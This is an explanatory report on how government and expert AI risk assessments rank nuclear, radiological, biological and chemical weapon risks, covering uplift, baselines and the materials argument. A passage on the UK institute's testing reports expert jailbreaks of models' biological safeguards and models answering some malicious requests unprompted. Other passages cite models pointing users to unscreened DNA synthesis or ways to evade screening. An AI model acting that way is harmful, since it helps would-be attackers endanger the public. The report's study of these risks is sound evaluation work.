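# How AI risk assessments rank nuclear threats against biological and chemical ones

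## What it means to rank nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks from AI

Since 2023, governments, scientific panels, research institutes and AI companies have tried to judge how much AI could help someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which policy documents abbreviate as CBRN. They focus mostly on general-purpose systems such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can explain science, pull together scattered information and answer follow-up questions from someone who is stuck. Most assessments rank biological weapons first and nuclear weapons low. This order is less odd than it may seem given how destructive nuclear weapons are, because the assessments rank how much AI could help someone make or use each weapon.

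This section is about AI helping a would-be attacker. AI in nuclear command systems is a separate risk, though the two are easily confused. A low ranking for AI-assisted bomb-making doesn't mean that the risk of letting AI make launch decisions is also low. A 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis mostly discussed nuclear hazards from AI in launch decisions and power plants.

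### The four kinds of weapon

A nuclear weapon draws its explosive force from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single one could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. It needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), which so far only states have produced. When assessments rank nuclear weapons low, the usual reason is that this material is hard to get. Anyone without a state's facilities would have to steal or buy it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, cite a dataset with 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of high-threat nuclear material; in 19 of them the material was later recovered. Building a working device also takes specialist engineering.

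A radiological weapon harms people through radiation or radioactive contamination, without a nuclear explosion. It needs radioactive material but not fissile material, and medicine and industry routinely use radioactive sources. Its likely toll is also much smaller than a nuclear weapon's. Assessments often group the two together, which hides the difference in materials. Because of that difference, a good reason for ranking nuclear weapons low may not apply to radiological ones.

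A biological weapon is a pathogen, such as a bacterium or virus, or a toxin that someone releases on purpose to cause disease or death. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence written by 96 experts and backed by some 30 governments, judged the materials and related information relatively easy to obtain. Skill is a bigger obstacle, because much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and seldom write down. The equipment is hard to control because legitimate research uses it too. The possible harm varies enormously. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) stresses that biological agents can copy themselves, so a small release could grow into a worldwide disaster, but this is true only of contagious agents, and a toxin stays more or less where it is released.

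A chemical weapon uses a toxic substance to injure or kill. Controls on dangerous chemicals and some of their ingredients are a main defence, though many toxic substances have industrial uses. Making a chemical weapon takes chemical skill and suitable equipment, and even some state programmes have failed to produce and spread large quantities. Since a chemical does not multiply, the harm depends on how much of it reaches people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people and injured many more when it attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995.

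An attacker has to get past all of these obstacles, and that has consequences for what AI can change. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the chance that a biological attack succeeds as a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage, given success at every stage before it. Language models help mainly where the obstacle is information. If a model doubles the chance of getting through the planning stage, it doubles the whole product. But if the chance of obtaining the material is close to zero, the doubled product is still close to zero. Anterola and colleagues use the same product for cyberattacks and, among the four kinds of weapon, only for biological ones, but the arithmetic fits the nuclear case even better. They caution that where a stage offers several routes, the chance that at least one works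 is higher than the chance for any single route, so one low figure for "materials" can make a risk look smaller than it is. They treat biological acquisition as such a stage.

### Uplift, baselines, novices and thresholds

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with a stated baseline. A model can answer hard questions perfectly and still give no uplift if its user could have found the same answers in a library. An uplift study compares the performance of a group given the model with that of a group given only the baseline. Because laws and treaties forbid much of the real work, researchers often set harmless tasks that require similar skills, or have experts grade written plans. Researchers also have to choose how large a difference counts. Gupta and colleagues call uplift "material" only when the difference is statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring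 scale.

Two assessments can disagree about the same model solely because they use different baselines. Gupta and colleagues compared their model with an ordinary internet search. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk uses a baseline of the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in common use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), successor to the 2025 survey, defines a related idea, marginal risk, as the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model might therefore give large uplift over the internet of 2021 but add almost no marginal risk if last year's model was nearly as good.

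The definition of "novice" varies just as much. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes the typical novice as having a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject and the typical expert as having a doctorate or more, but it criticizes some studies for counting any member of the public as a novice and others for giving no definition. Gupta and colleagues set education limits for each type of weapon, to exclude people who knew too little to act on a model's advice or too much to need it. Their chemical, biological and radiological participants needed at least one relevant college course and could not have finished a degree in the field. Their nuclear participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science, with no minimum, because they reasoned that introductory physics teaches little about weapon design.

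That second reason is open to challenge. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), states and similarly resourced groups may gain relatively less from AI because they start with more capability, but a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when added to specialist staff and advanced laboratories. This is particularly relevant to the nuclear ranking, because a study of novices provides little evidence about a government that already has fissile material or the means to make it.

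A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or to stop. A risk threshold instead limits the likelihood and severity of harm that the company will accept. Koessler and colleagues (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies had defined their limits by capability and did not seem to use risk thresholds. A company can therefore announce that a model has reached a threshold without having estimated how many people might die as a result.

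### Explicit rankings and rankings by coverage

Some documents rank these risks explicitly. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* rates the risk that AI expands access to nuclear and radiological weapons as "lower" than the chemical and biological risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on tests of language models, ranks biological threats above chemical ones on the grounds of cost-effectiveness, ease of concealment, virulence and capacity to disrupt society.

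More often, readers have to infer a ranking by coverage, from what a document studies, tests or safeguards and what it leaves out. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones. Its glossary defines biological and chemical weapons but mentions nuclear weapons only in the entry for CBRN. Among the three developers' thresholds that Anterola and colleagues compare, Anthropic's and OpenAI's similarly name chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's covers CBRN as a whole.

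An explicit ranking is stronger evidence of how writers judge the risks than their choice of which weapons to cover. Writers may leave a weapon out because they think the risk is small, but they may also lack the classified data needed to study it, or expect a government laboratory to study it. Habit also plays some part, since researchers do more testing in fields that already have ready-made tests.

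### Three things a ranking can order

Suppose an assessment does state that one weapon ranks above another. It could still mean any of three things.

A ranking could compare the harm one successful attack would cause. On this measure, nuclear weapons and contagious pathogens rank far above the other threats, and AI hardly affects the order.

Ranking these risks could mean comparing the probability of an attack, for which past plots give some guidance. Gupta and colleagues drew on a database of incidents involving non-state actors and counted the plots with an apparent intent to release an agent: 387 chemical, 89 biological and 42 radiological. The plotters actually used an agent in 214 of the chemical cases, 23 of the biological and 3 of the radiological. Eleven chemical attacks caused 100 or more casualties; no biological or radiological attack did. Chemical weapons therefore rank first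 by a wide margin on past experience, and the case for ranking biological weapons first rests on a kind of attack that this record does not contain. Short records tend to miss rare disasters, so the absence does not refute that case, but the case depends more on argument and modelling than on counting past attacks.

The third possibility is the expected harm that AI adds. Anterola and colleagues compute expected harm as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm of a success. AI's share is the total with AI minus the total without it. Rolling attempts and success into one yearly probability, and holding the harm per attack fixed, gives a simpler version:

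added expected deaths = (probability with AI − probability without AI) × deaths per attack

Holding the harm fixed is a simplification, because AI might also make an attack worse. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates a higher success rate for catastrophic terrorism as highly likely and greater severity as a realistic possibility. These ratings describe how likely each increase is, not how large it would be.

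An example shows how the three measures come apart. Every number in it is invented, and none is anybody's estimate of a real risk.

| Invented case | Yearly probability without AI | Yearly probability with AI | Deaths per attack | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Nuclear | 0.010% | 0.011% | 500,000 | 5 |
| Chemical | 1% | 1.5% | 500 | 2.5 |

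In the biological row, AI raises the probability by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001, which multiplied by 1,000,000 gives 1,000. The nuclear probability rises by 0.00001, which multiplied by 500,000 gives 5. The chemical probability rises by 0.005, which multiplied by 500 gives 2.5.

Chemical weapons rank first by probability, with or without AI, but last by deaths per attack and by added expected deaths. The biological attack is only twice as deadly as the nuclear one, yet AI adds 200 times as many expected deaths from biological attacks as from nuclear ones. Someone can consider nuclear weapons extremely dangerous and still rank them near the bottom of a list of AI risks, because that ranking reflects what AI changes. Without any AI, the nuclear weapon already accounts for 50 expected deaths a year (0.0001 times 500,000), against 5 for the chemical weapon.

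The order of the lower places in this list depends on small differences in probability. If AI raises the nuclear probability only to 0.0104%, it adds 2 expected deaths, and nuclear drops below chemical. The two change places at 0.0105%, and it is hard to imagine a test of a chatbot that could measure so small a difference. First place is less sensitive to errors in probability, since AI's effect on the probability of a biological attack would have to be 200 times smaller for nuclear to draw level. But first place depends heavily on the assumed death toll. If the contagious pathogen is replaced with a toxin that kills 500, the same doubling of probability adds half a death a year and biological weapons rank last, so people who rank "biological" first are usually ranking pandemics first.

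Assessments almost never fill in this formula. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that uplift studies are so common for CBRN risks because nobody has reliable estimates for such rare, high-impact events. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical limit for biology and concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Assessors therefore mostly measure uplift on some task, which is related to the bracketed term in the formula but not equal to it. A 20-point gain in the score of a written plan might correspond to a large rise in the probability of an attack or to almost none.

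This report covers assessments from the US and UK governments, the *International AI Safety Report*, the research institute RAND, expert groups that compared several kinds of weapon, and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It also covers laws that name all four kinds of weapon. These sources matter because governments and companies act on them, or because the other sources rely on their evidence.

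## The US and UK governments' assessments, 2023 to 2026

The main public assessments from the United States and the United Kingdom contain far more about biology and chemistry than about nuclear weapons, even though both governments have evidence about nuclear risk that others lack. They hold intelligence on terrorist groups, and because they have nuclear arsenals, they can check an AI model's answers against facts that no university or company possesses. Readers have to infer the ranking mostly from how much space each threat gets. When an American official publicly explained her office's choice, none of her reasons concerned how bad a nuclear attack would be.

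### The Department of Homeland Security report

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess how AI might help people develop or produce CBRN weapons. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, then headed by Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, carried out the assessment. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the office consulted the Department of Energy, private AI laboratories, academics and outside evaluators of AI models, and finished a 24-page report in late April 2024. DHS released only selected portions that month, MeriTalk reported, and published the full text in June.

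The president had asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. But CDO Magazine, in *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), gave the report's focus as "AI-enabled chemical and biological agents", although its headline also mentioned nuclear threats. The office did use the term CBRN in its general warnings. Bloomberg Government, in *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), quoted one about attackers' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

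The DHS report's details were mostly about chemistry and biology. Nextgov, in *DHS report details AI's potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), quoted the office's view that known limitations in US biological and chemical security rules, combined with more use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. The office thought public AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons. Access to a laboratory was still a hurdle, but "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers, might let people get around it, possibly anonymously.

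The recommendations also focus on biological and chemical threats. FedScoop reported in *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* that the office wanted criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data, such as genetic sequences associated with a pathogen's ability to cause disease, out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. It also wanted extra credentials for access to high-risk scientific databases, identity checks on customers for high-risk tools, and a designated official in biological laboratories to guard the point where digital designs become physical things. For language models, it proposed standard test questions with a threshold for unacceptably dangerous answers, though FedScoop found it unclear what that would involve. The recommendations covered nuclear weapons mainly as part of the whole CBRN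 group, as in one for common federal rules on what to classify.

Many of these measures would do little against a nuclear weapon. A private customer might use a cloud lab to turn information into chemical or biological material, but no company lets remote customers order highly enriched uranium. The emphasis on chemistry and biology is therefore at least partly due to a civilian security department being able to find gaps to close there.

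The office did not claim that AI had already made such attacks easy. Axios, in *DHS*, reported that the office found some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, produced made-up information and raised doubts about the validity of their data. The office expected further development to make them more accurate, so it was largely concerned with the technology's future capabilities.

### Why chemistry and biology came first

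In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, an interview for the news outlet GZERO, Nover asked Callahan which of the four threats she considered most urgent. She said she didn't want to give away too many secrets about where the threats were, but she gave three reasons for the emphasis on chemistry and biology. AI-driven innovation was further along in those fields than in the others, some AI models already contained chemical and biological formulas, and the Department of Energy, which specializes in radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a separate classified report.

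None of these reasons is about severity. The state of innovation and the contents of existing models affect how soon AI could make a difference. The Energy Department's report reflects a division of labour, which could have kept nuclear weapons out of the DHS report even if Callahan had thought them the worst of the four. Nover asked her whether the choice was less about severity and more about what the country would face soonest. She replied that any threat from a weapon of mass destruction is low in probability and high in impact, that her office was concerned about all of them at all times, and that AI's use in chemistry and biology was more mature.

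Callahan's reasons about timing are still some evidence for a ranking, because AI could change the probability of an attack first in fields where useful AI tools already exist. This supports ranking chemistry and biology first for 2024, but it supports the same order in later years only if the other fields fail to catch up. Citing the DHS report as proof that AI-assisted nuclear terrorism is a minor risk goes beyond what Callahan claimed.

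Of the two timing reasons, the gap in what models contain may last longer than the lead in AI-driven innovation. Models contain a great deal of chemistry and biology because scientists publish it, while states keep the details of nuclear weapon design secret. A capable model might work out some of the missing details, but if secrecy explains the gap, time alone will not close it. Engineers could reduce the lead in innovation by building better AI tools for nuclear science, as they have for biology. Callahan did not separate the two reasons or say how much of the order she expected to be temporary.

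She also told Nover that a deeper look at AI had left her more sanguine, because the technology was at an early stage, developers were willing to cooperate, and physically making a weapon remained hard. Her office's approach was "pathway defeat", which means stopping an attacker at whichever step between idea and weapon offers the best chance. Blocking one step is enough, and the scarcity of fissile material already largely blocks the nuclear pathway. An office looking for new places to intervene would naturally turn to pathways that are less well blocked. Callahan alluded to the chemical pathway when she said it would be great to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards on the books. That federal programme for securing dangerous chemicals had lapsed in 2023.

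Biology also had the more vivid demonstration. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an opinion piece in Time, Hersman and Nelson (2026) describe a 2023 briefing that Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, gave to officials next door to the White House. He brought a sealed container of test tubes holding ingredients that could cause a pandemic if properly assembled, and he said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe along with advice on weather and targets. The demonstration is weak evidence of uplift because Casagrande was an expert, he had not assembled anything, and the story includes no comparison with what he could have found without the chatbot. Nobody could have staged a nuclear version, since it would have required fissile material.

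### The Energy Department's classified report

Callahan disclosed the subject of the Energy Department's report and that it was classified, but not its conclusions. The classification gives little indication of what they were, because a reassuring result can be as sensitive as an alarming one. An evaluator needs the right answer to test whether a model knows something secret about nuclear weapons, and publishing the questions with the model's marks would show readers which of its answers were right or wrong. A government could therefore have good reason to keep a test secret even if the model failed it completely.

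The Department of Energy contributed to the DHS report as well as writing its own, and its nuclear agency, the NNSA, has worked with the developer Anthropic on testing AI models for nuclear risks. This is some evidence that officials did not dismiss nuclear risk from AI, but it doesn't show what they found.

The division of labour also skewed the public record towards chemistry and biology. The department that concentrated on those fields published its report, while the department responsible for nuclear threats classified its own. The much larger number of public pages on chemistry and biology therefore partly reflects classification, not only greater concern about those threats.

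### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The US administration that took office in January 2025 moved away from the language of AI safety but kept weapons risks in its AI policy. At a summit in Paris that winter, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *National Security and the AI Action Plan*. Steptoe notes that the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with explosives and ties them closely to national security.

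That list is unranked, and the testing duty is also general. CAISI is to lead evaluations of the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* adds that other agencies with expertise in biological risks are to help.

The White House plan lists the weapons as equals but gives biology the most coverage. It has a separate section on biosecurity and includes measures on nucleic acid synthesis screening, the checks that companies run before they make DNA or RNA to order.

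The Center for Health Security also points out that the testing provision resembles one in an earlier National Security Memorandum on AI. Interest in testing therefore continued through a change of government that altered much else in AI policy, so the concern is harder to attribute to one administration's outlook. But the two administrations may have relied on much the same specialists, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

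The screening of gene synthesis orders explains some of biology's prominence in these assessments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, an industry group of gene synthesis companies has a common protocol for checking both the sequences ordered and the customers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology works with such companies on better standards and on the risks from AI tools for biological design. Current measures, which compare orders against lists, have gaps, and CSIS called them uneven in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. AI adds to the concern because a design tool might produce a dangerous sequence that no list contains.

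Governments have guarded fissile material for decades, and AI does not obviously make those storage sites less secure. DNA synthesis is a commercial service with uneven checks, which AI might weaken directly. A government could therefore prioritize fixing biological safeguards, whichever weapon it considers most dangerous.

Testing chatbots covers only part of the biological risk. The Center for Health Security stresses that general-purpose language models pose different biosecurity risks from specialized biological models. CSIS, a Washington research institute, recommended that CAISI test the leading biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, with support from the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. It also asked lawmakers to fund CAISI in proportion to its responsibilities. If the government follows this advice, the difference in coverage will widen, since each new class of biological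 tool is a reason to add more biological tests.

### The British papers of October 2023

The British government published several papers before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The best known, *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. Ministers used it to prepare for the summit, but the government said it did not represent government policy. A companion paper, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments. After the summit, the government published *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the delegates' discussions. The three documents name slightly different weapons.

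| Document | Weapons named in its passage on misuse | Whose misuse | How much AI helped at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper (UK Government) | Biological, chemical | Bad actors, including less sophisticated ones | Impact on biological and chemical security still limited |
| Security paper (UK Government) | Chemical, biological, radiological | Violent non-state actors | Could help assemble knowledge; other barriers persist but have been falling |
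| Summit roundtable on misuse (UK Government) | Biological, chemical | Less sophisticated bad actors | Made attacks slightly easier |

The security paper is the most interesting of the three because it could draw on intelligence and because it included radiological weapons but left out nuclear ones. The government gave no reason for the omission. It is what one would expect if access to materials were decisive, but the paper's scope offers other explanations. The paper excluded military risks from AI, and so the actors most likely to build a nuclear weapon. It also looked only as far as 2025, and a nuclear programme starting from nothing would be very unlikely to finish by then, even with AI's help. Finally, the paper introduced its list of three weapon types with "including", so they were examples.

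In 2023, British officials judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" continue to impede the use of AI for sophisticated physical attacks, which on their scale means a probability of 95 to 100%. They listed components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge as barriers, but warned that such barriers had been falling and that AI could speed the fall. They ranked digital risks, such as cyberattacks and fraud, as the most likely and the most damaging up to 2025, and so placed all four types of CBRN weapon below hacking for that period.

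The discussion paper explicitly warned against reading its coverage as a ranking, because it covered only a few important misuse risks and was not meant to downplay the rest. Its evidence on biology and chemistry was suggestive. Studies had shown that models could explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials. Models also had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and could send instructions to laboratory robots or cloud labs. Experts disagreed about how much any of this mattered for biosecurity. The paper also acknowledged that it was unclear whether models added anything to ordinary tools such as web search, because the studies did not yet control for those tools and so had no baseline for measuring uplift. The British focus in 2023, like Callahan's in 2024, depended a good deal on what models might soon be able to do.

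### What the AI Security Institute measured

Britain set up an institute in 2023 to test advanced models and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. For two years the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, appeared in December 2025 and covers models released up to October of that year. The institute had by then tested more than 30 systems.

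The institute's simplest tests were written questions. It asked both the models and people with doctorates or equivalent experience more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and a similar number on chemistry. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, which works out to roughly 61% of the marks. The models were catching up quickly in chemistry.

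Knowledge of this kind was never the main obstacle to a biological weapon, so the troubleshooting results matter more. An experienced scientist can often guess why an experiment failed, and much of that skill is the tacit knowledge that earlier assessments had counted on as a barrier. Experts scored 44% on questions about failed or doubtful biology experiments, while the most advanced models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. By late 2025, every leading model that the institute tested was better than the experts at troubleshooting. Models had been poor at troubleshooting from photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish, but some began to beat the experts at this too in mid-2025.

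The institute also compared using AI with using only the internet, which the 2023 discussion paper had not done. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Some used leading AI models and others used only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

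Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 4.7 does not make success 4.7 times as likely. As an illustration, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 with AI, which is a success rate of 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or 54%. If half the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would imply a success rate of 82% with AI. Both gains are large, and chance is an unlikely explanation because even the bottom of the confidence interval is well above 1.

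In its wider work on model-written protocols, the institute scores each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. It checked some of the protocols in a laboratory to validate the scores. It also reports that novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This is more direct evidence of practical ability than scores for written protocols, but the published statement includes no figure for novices without a model, and people who consult a model often may simply be more diligent.

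In the tests, models could retrieve the genetic sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, even when the instructions did not name the sequences. But they struggled to complete the design from start to finish, for instance by joining sequences in the wrong order. The institute cautions that results from controlled tasks may not carry over to the real world. It also says that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it doesn't always give them the best tools or the most computing time. Newer models have since been released, so its figures are more likely to be too low than too high for current models.

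Together, these results make the case for concern about biology much stronger than it was in 2023. They add less to the case for concern about chemistry, because the plasmid work, the study of non-experts and the main protocol tests are all biological. The institute usually names the two fields together, so anyone who read only the heading "Chemistry & biology" would overestimate how much is publicly known about AI and chemical weapons.

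The report has no nuclear or radiological results. The institute lists the fields in which it evaluates models, and only chemistry and biology are tied to a CBRN weapon. The government's summary, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (UK Government, 2025), includes the same two. This coverage implicitly ranks chemical and biological threats above nuclear ones, but that ranking should carry limited weight because the institute describes the published material as a selection and withholds details of its high-risk tests. It could have done nuclear testing and chosen not to mention it, or left the subject to another part of government.

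One finding suggests that ranking some risks above others can change the risks themselves. The institute tries to "jailbreak" models, or get around their safeguards, and it compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked across a range of biological misuse requests on the older model, and more than seven hours on the newer one. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get around. Developers had built some protections only for biological requests, and models answered certain other malicious requests without a jailbreak.

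If developers guard against biological misuse because everyone ranks it first, other kinds of misuse make up a growing share of what a determined user can still get from a model. It is uncertain how far this applies to nuclear weapons, since the institute's comparison refers only to "non-biological" misuse. The comparison does suggest that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to safeguard without hampering legitimate work. Nuclear weapon design seems to be such a subject, unlike most of biology.

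### Whether secrecy hides the nuclear risk

Officials might privately rank nuclear weapons much higher than their publications suggest. The Energy Department classified its report, Callahan declined to reveal secrets about where the threats lay, and the British institute reported mostly in private for two years.

The objection is right about what silence can show. Suppose a government finds that AI gives real help with nuclear weapons. It will probably keep quiet, so as not to advertise the fact. Suppose it finds that AI gives no help. It may well keep quiet then too, because the tests contain secrets. If silence is about equally likely in both cases, then

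P(silence | high nuclear risk) ÷ P(silence | low nuclear risk) ≈ 1

and evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave everyone's estimate where it was. One can argue for a ratio slightly to either side. A government with a reassuring result has some incentive to publish a short summary of it, which would make silence a little worrying. A government with an alarming result has some incentive to impose visible restrictions aimed at nuclear knowledge in AI models, and the absence of such restrictions would be a little comforting. Neither consideration seems strong enough to build on.

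Thin public coverage does not show whether the nuclear risk is low or high. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, as quoted in Professional Security's *AI safety report*, biological and chemical risks are also hard to assess because much of the relevant research is classified. If hidden evidence could raise the nuclear estimate, it could raise the others as well. The British security paper of 2023 is weak evidence of a low nuclear risk. It drew on intelligence assessments and named radiological weapons but not nuclear ones, but it also excluded military risks and covered only a short period.

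The case for ranking nuclear weapons low among non-state threats rests on the difficulty of getting fissile material, which good advice on weapon design does not remove. That difficulty is public knowledge, so the case depends little on what governments have left unsaid. Secret evidence could overturn the ranking only if it concerned access to material, for example by showing that AI helps people steal it or evade export controls.

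Hersman and Nelson argue that AI can help people get round export controls and hide their tracks. They say companies cannot deal with the problem alone because they lack classified intelligence, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and data on suspicious users. They want partnerships in which people with security clearances from both sides examine the evidence together. They also suggest that a lack of classified data is part of the reason AI laboratories have retreated from some safety commitments, but they offer no evidence for that explanation, and commercial pressure would explain the retreat equally well.

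Their main complaint is that testing focuses too much on one scenario, the lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. They say a test for that scenario reveals little about sarin, because making a chemical weapon involves entirely different technical steps. The same is true of explosives and of biological agents that do not spread from person to person. Even these critics do not single out nuclear weapons as the neglected danger. They want more attention to less destructive but more probable attacks, which would move chemical weapons and explosives up the ranking and leave nuclear weapons roughly where they are.

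Hersman and Nelson also regard threats from states as dangerously under-examined, and the secrecy objection is strongest for these threats. A government that already has the nuclear material still has to design and engineer a weapon, and an assessor needs classified knowledge to judge whether a model's advice on that work is any good. The British security paper excluded military risks, and Callahan left nuclear threats to a report that the public cannot read. These assessments give no basis for ranking nuclear weapons low when the threat is a state programme.

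## The International AI Safety Report, 2024 to 2026

The American and British papers mostly leave readers to infer a ranking, but the *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of scientists, stated one explicitly in January 2025. A single sentence ranks nuclear and radiological weapons below chemical and biological ones, mainly because the materials are hard to get. The same project had declined to assess nuclear risk in May 2024, and the weapons section of the next edition, published in February 2026, contained no such ranking.

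The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley Park summit, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it throughout. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings in May 2024, with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025. Two shorter Key Updates came out later that year. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered capabilities and risks in October, and an update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards in November. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026.

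Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers have full discretion over the text. The writers summarise existing research and do not test models themselves, so a subject that few people study openly will get little space, however dangerous it is.

| Document | Weapons examined in its discussion of misuse | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Biological | Not assessed, for lack of scientific work |
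| First full edition, January 2025 | Biological, chemical | Ranked "lower" because materials are hard to get |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | Biological | Named only as part of CBRN, in passages on developers' safeguards |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | None in detail | Named only in a list of what company safety frameworks cover |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Biological, chemical | Named in the weapons section only in a description of Anthropic's policy |

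### From no assessment to a ranking

The interim report's section on "dual use science", research that people can use for good or harm, is about biology. Bengio and colleagues explained that there was too little scientific work to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear misuse, so the section's focus on biology is not evidence that those risks were small.

Bengio noted that AI tools could generate plausible new toxic molecules, and that laboratories could already automate parts of chemical synthesis. Experts were unsure whether that automation would carry over to biology, because living systems are harder to work with. Chemistry was therefore ahead of biology in automation, yet only biology got an assessment. Chemistry presumably lacked research on misuse, since there was plenty on the technology.

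Even on biology, the 2024 report found no clear current threat from general-purpose AI. The few studies that compared AI with the internet had mixed results, and none had examined whether AI helped people with practical laboratory work.

The January 2025 report covered chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and it ranked the threat from nuclear and radiological weapons, which had not been assessed before, as "lower". It supported the addition of chemical weapons with research on chemical design tools and on ways around controls on dangerous chemicals, but it cited no source for the nuclear and radiological ranking. A nearby sentence does have a reference, but it is about the separate danger of letting AI make nuclear launch decisions. The wording, "is considered lower", also doesn't specify who made that judgment.

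Few specialists would dispute the uncited claim that fissile material is hard to get. But the May report described the science as insufficient, and the January report cited no new science. The ranking is best read as the informed opinion of a large group of experts, most of whom work on AI and not on weapons. It did not come from testing models on nuclear questions.

### The argument from materials

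The *International AI Safety Report* gives the reason for the ranking in half a sentence. Written out in full, the argument seems to be this:

1. An attacker needs both the material for a weapon and the knowledge to make and use it.
2. AI adds to an attacker's knowledge but does little to supply material.
3. The material for nuclear and radiological weapons is hard to get, while the material for chemical and biological weapons is relatively easy to get.
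4. Therefore, AI does less to expand access to nuclear and radiological weapons than to chemical and biological ones.

The argument as written includes only the third premise and the conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow without something like the first two. If AI could supply fissile material, the material's scarcity would be a reason to worry more about AI.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but by the report's own evidence the second is false for biology and chemistry. In 2025 the International AI Safety Report said that AI could sometimes tell users how to get around controls on dangerous biological and chemical agents. Language models could direct a customer to DNA synthesis companies that don't screen orders, or suggest ways to evade the screening software. One study found that some screening software missed a large proportion of dangerous sequences that AI tools had redesigned,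 although updated software caught around 97% of them.

This failure supports the conclusion. Biological material stays out of the wrong hands partly because people don't know where or how to get it, and AI can weaken that barrier. Fissile material is scarce for physical and political reasons, so knowing more about it does not make it available. The second premise only has to hold for nuclear weapons, where it is most plausible. If it does, AI helps a biological attacker with both material and knowledge, and a nuclear attacker with little except knowledge. The main exception would be AI that helps someone steal material or deceive export officials, which the International AI Safety Report does not discuss.

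In the third premise, "relatively easy" describes the materials for chemical and biological weapons, not the weapons themselves. The International AI Safety Report acknowledges that even state programmes have failed at mass production, stabilisation and effective dispersal. An attacker with the right materials can still fail at any of these stages. Easy access to materials therefore increases how much AI's advice could achieve, but it doesn't show how much the advice does achieve.

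Their second reason for singling out chemical and biological weapons was that information about them is widely available. Bengio had mentioned the same fact in 2024 while explaining why uplift was unclear, but by 2025 it had become a reason for concern.

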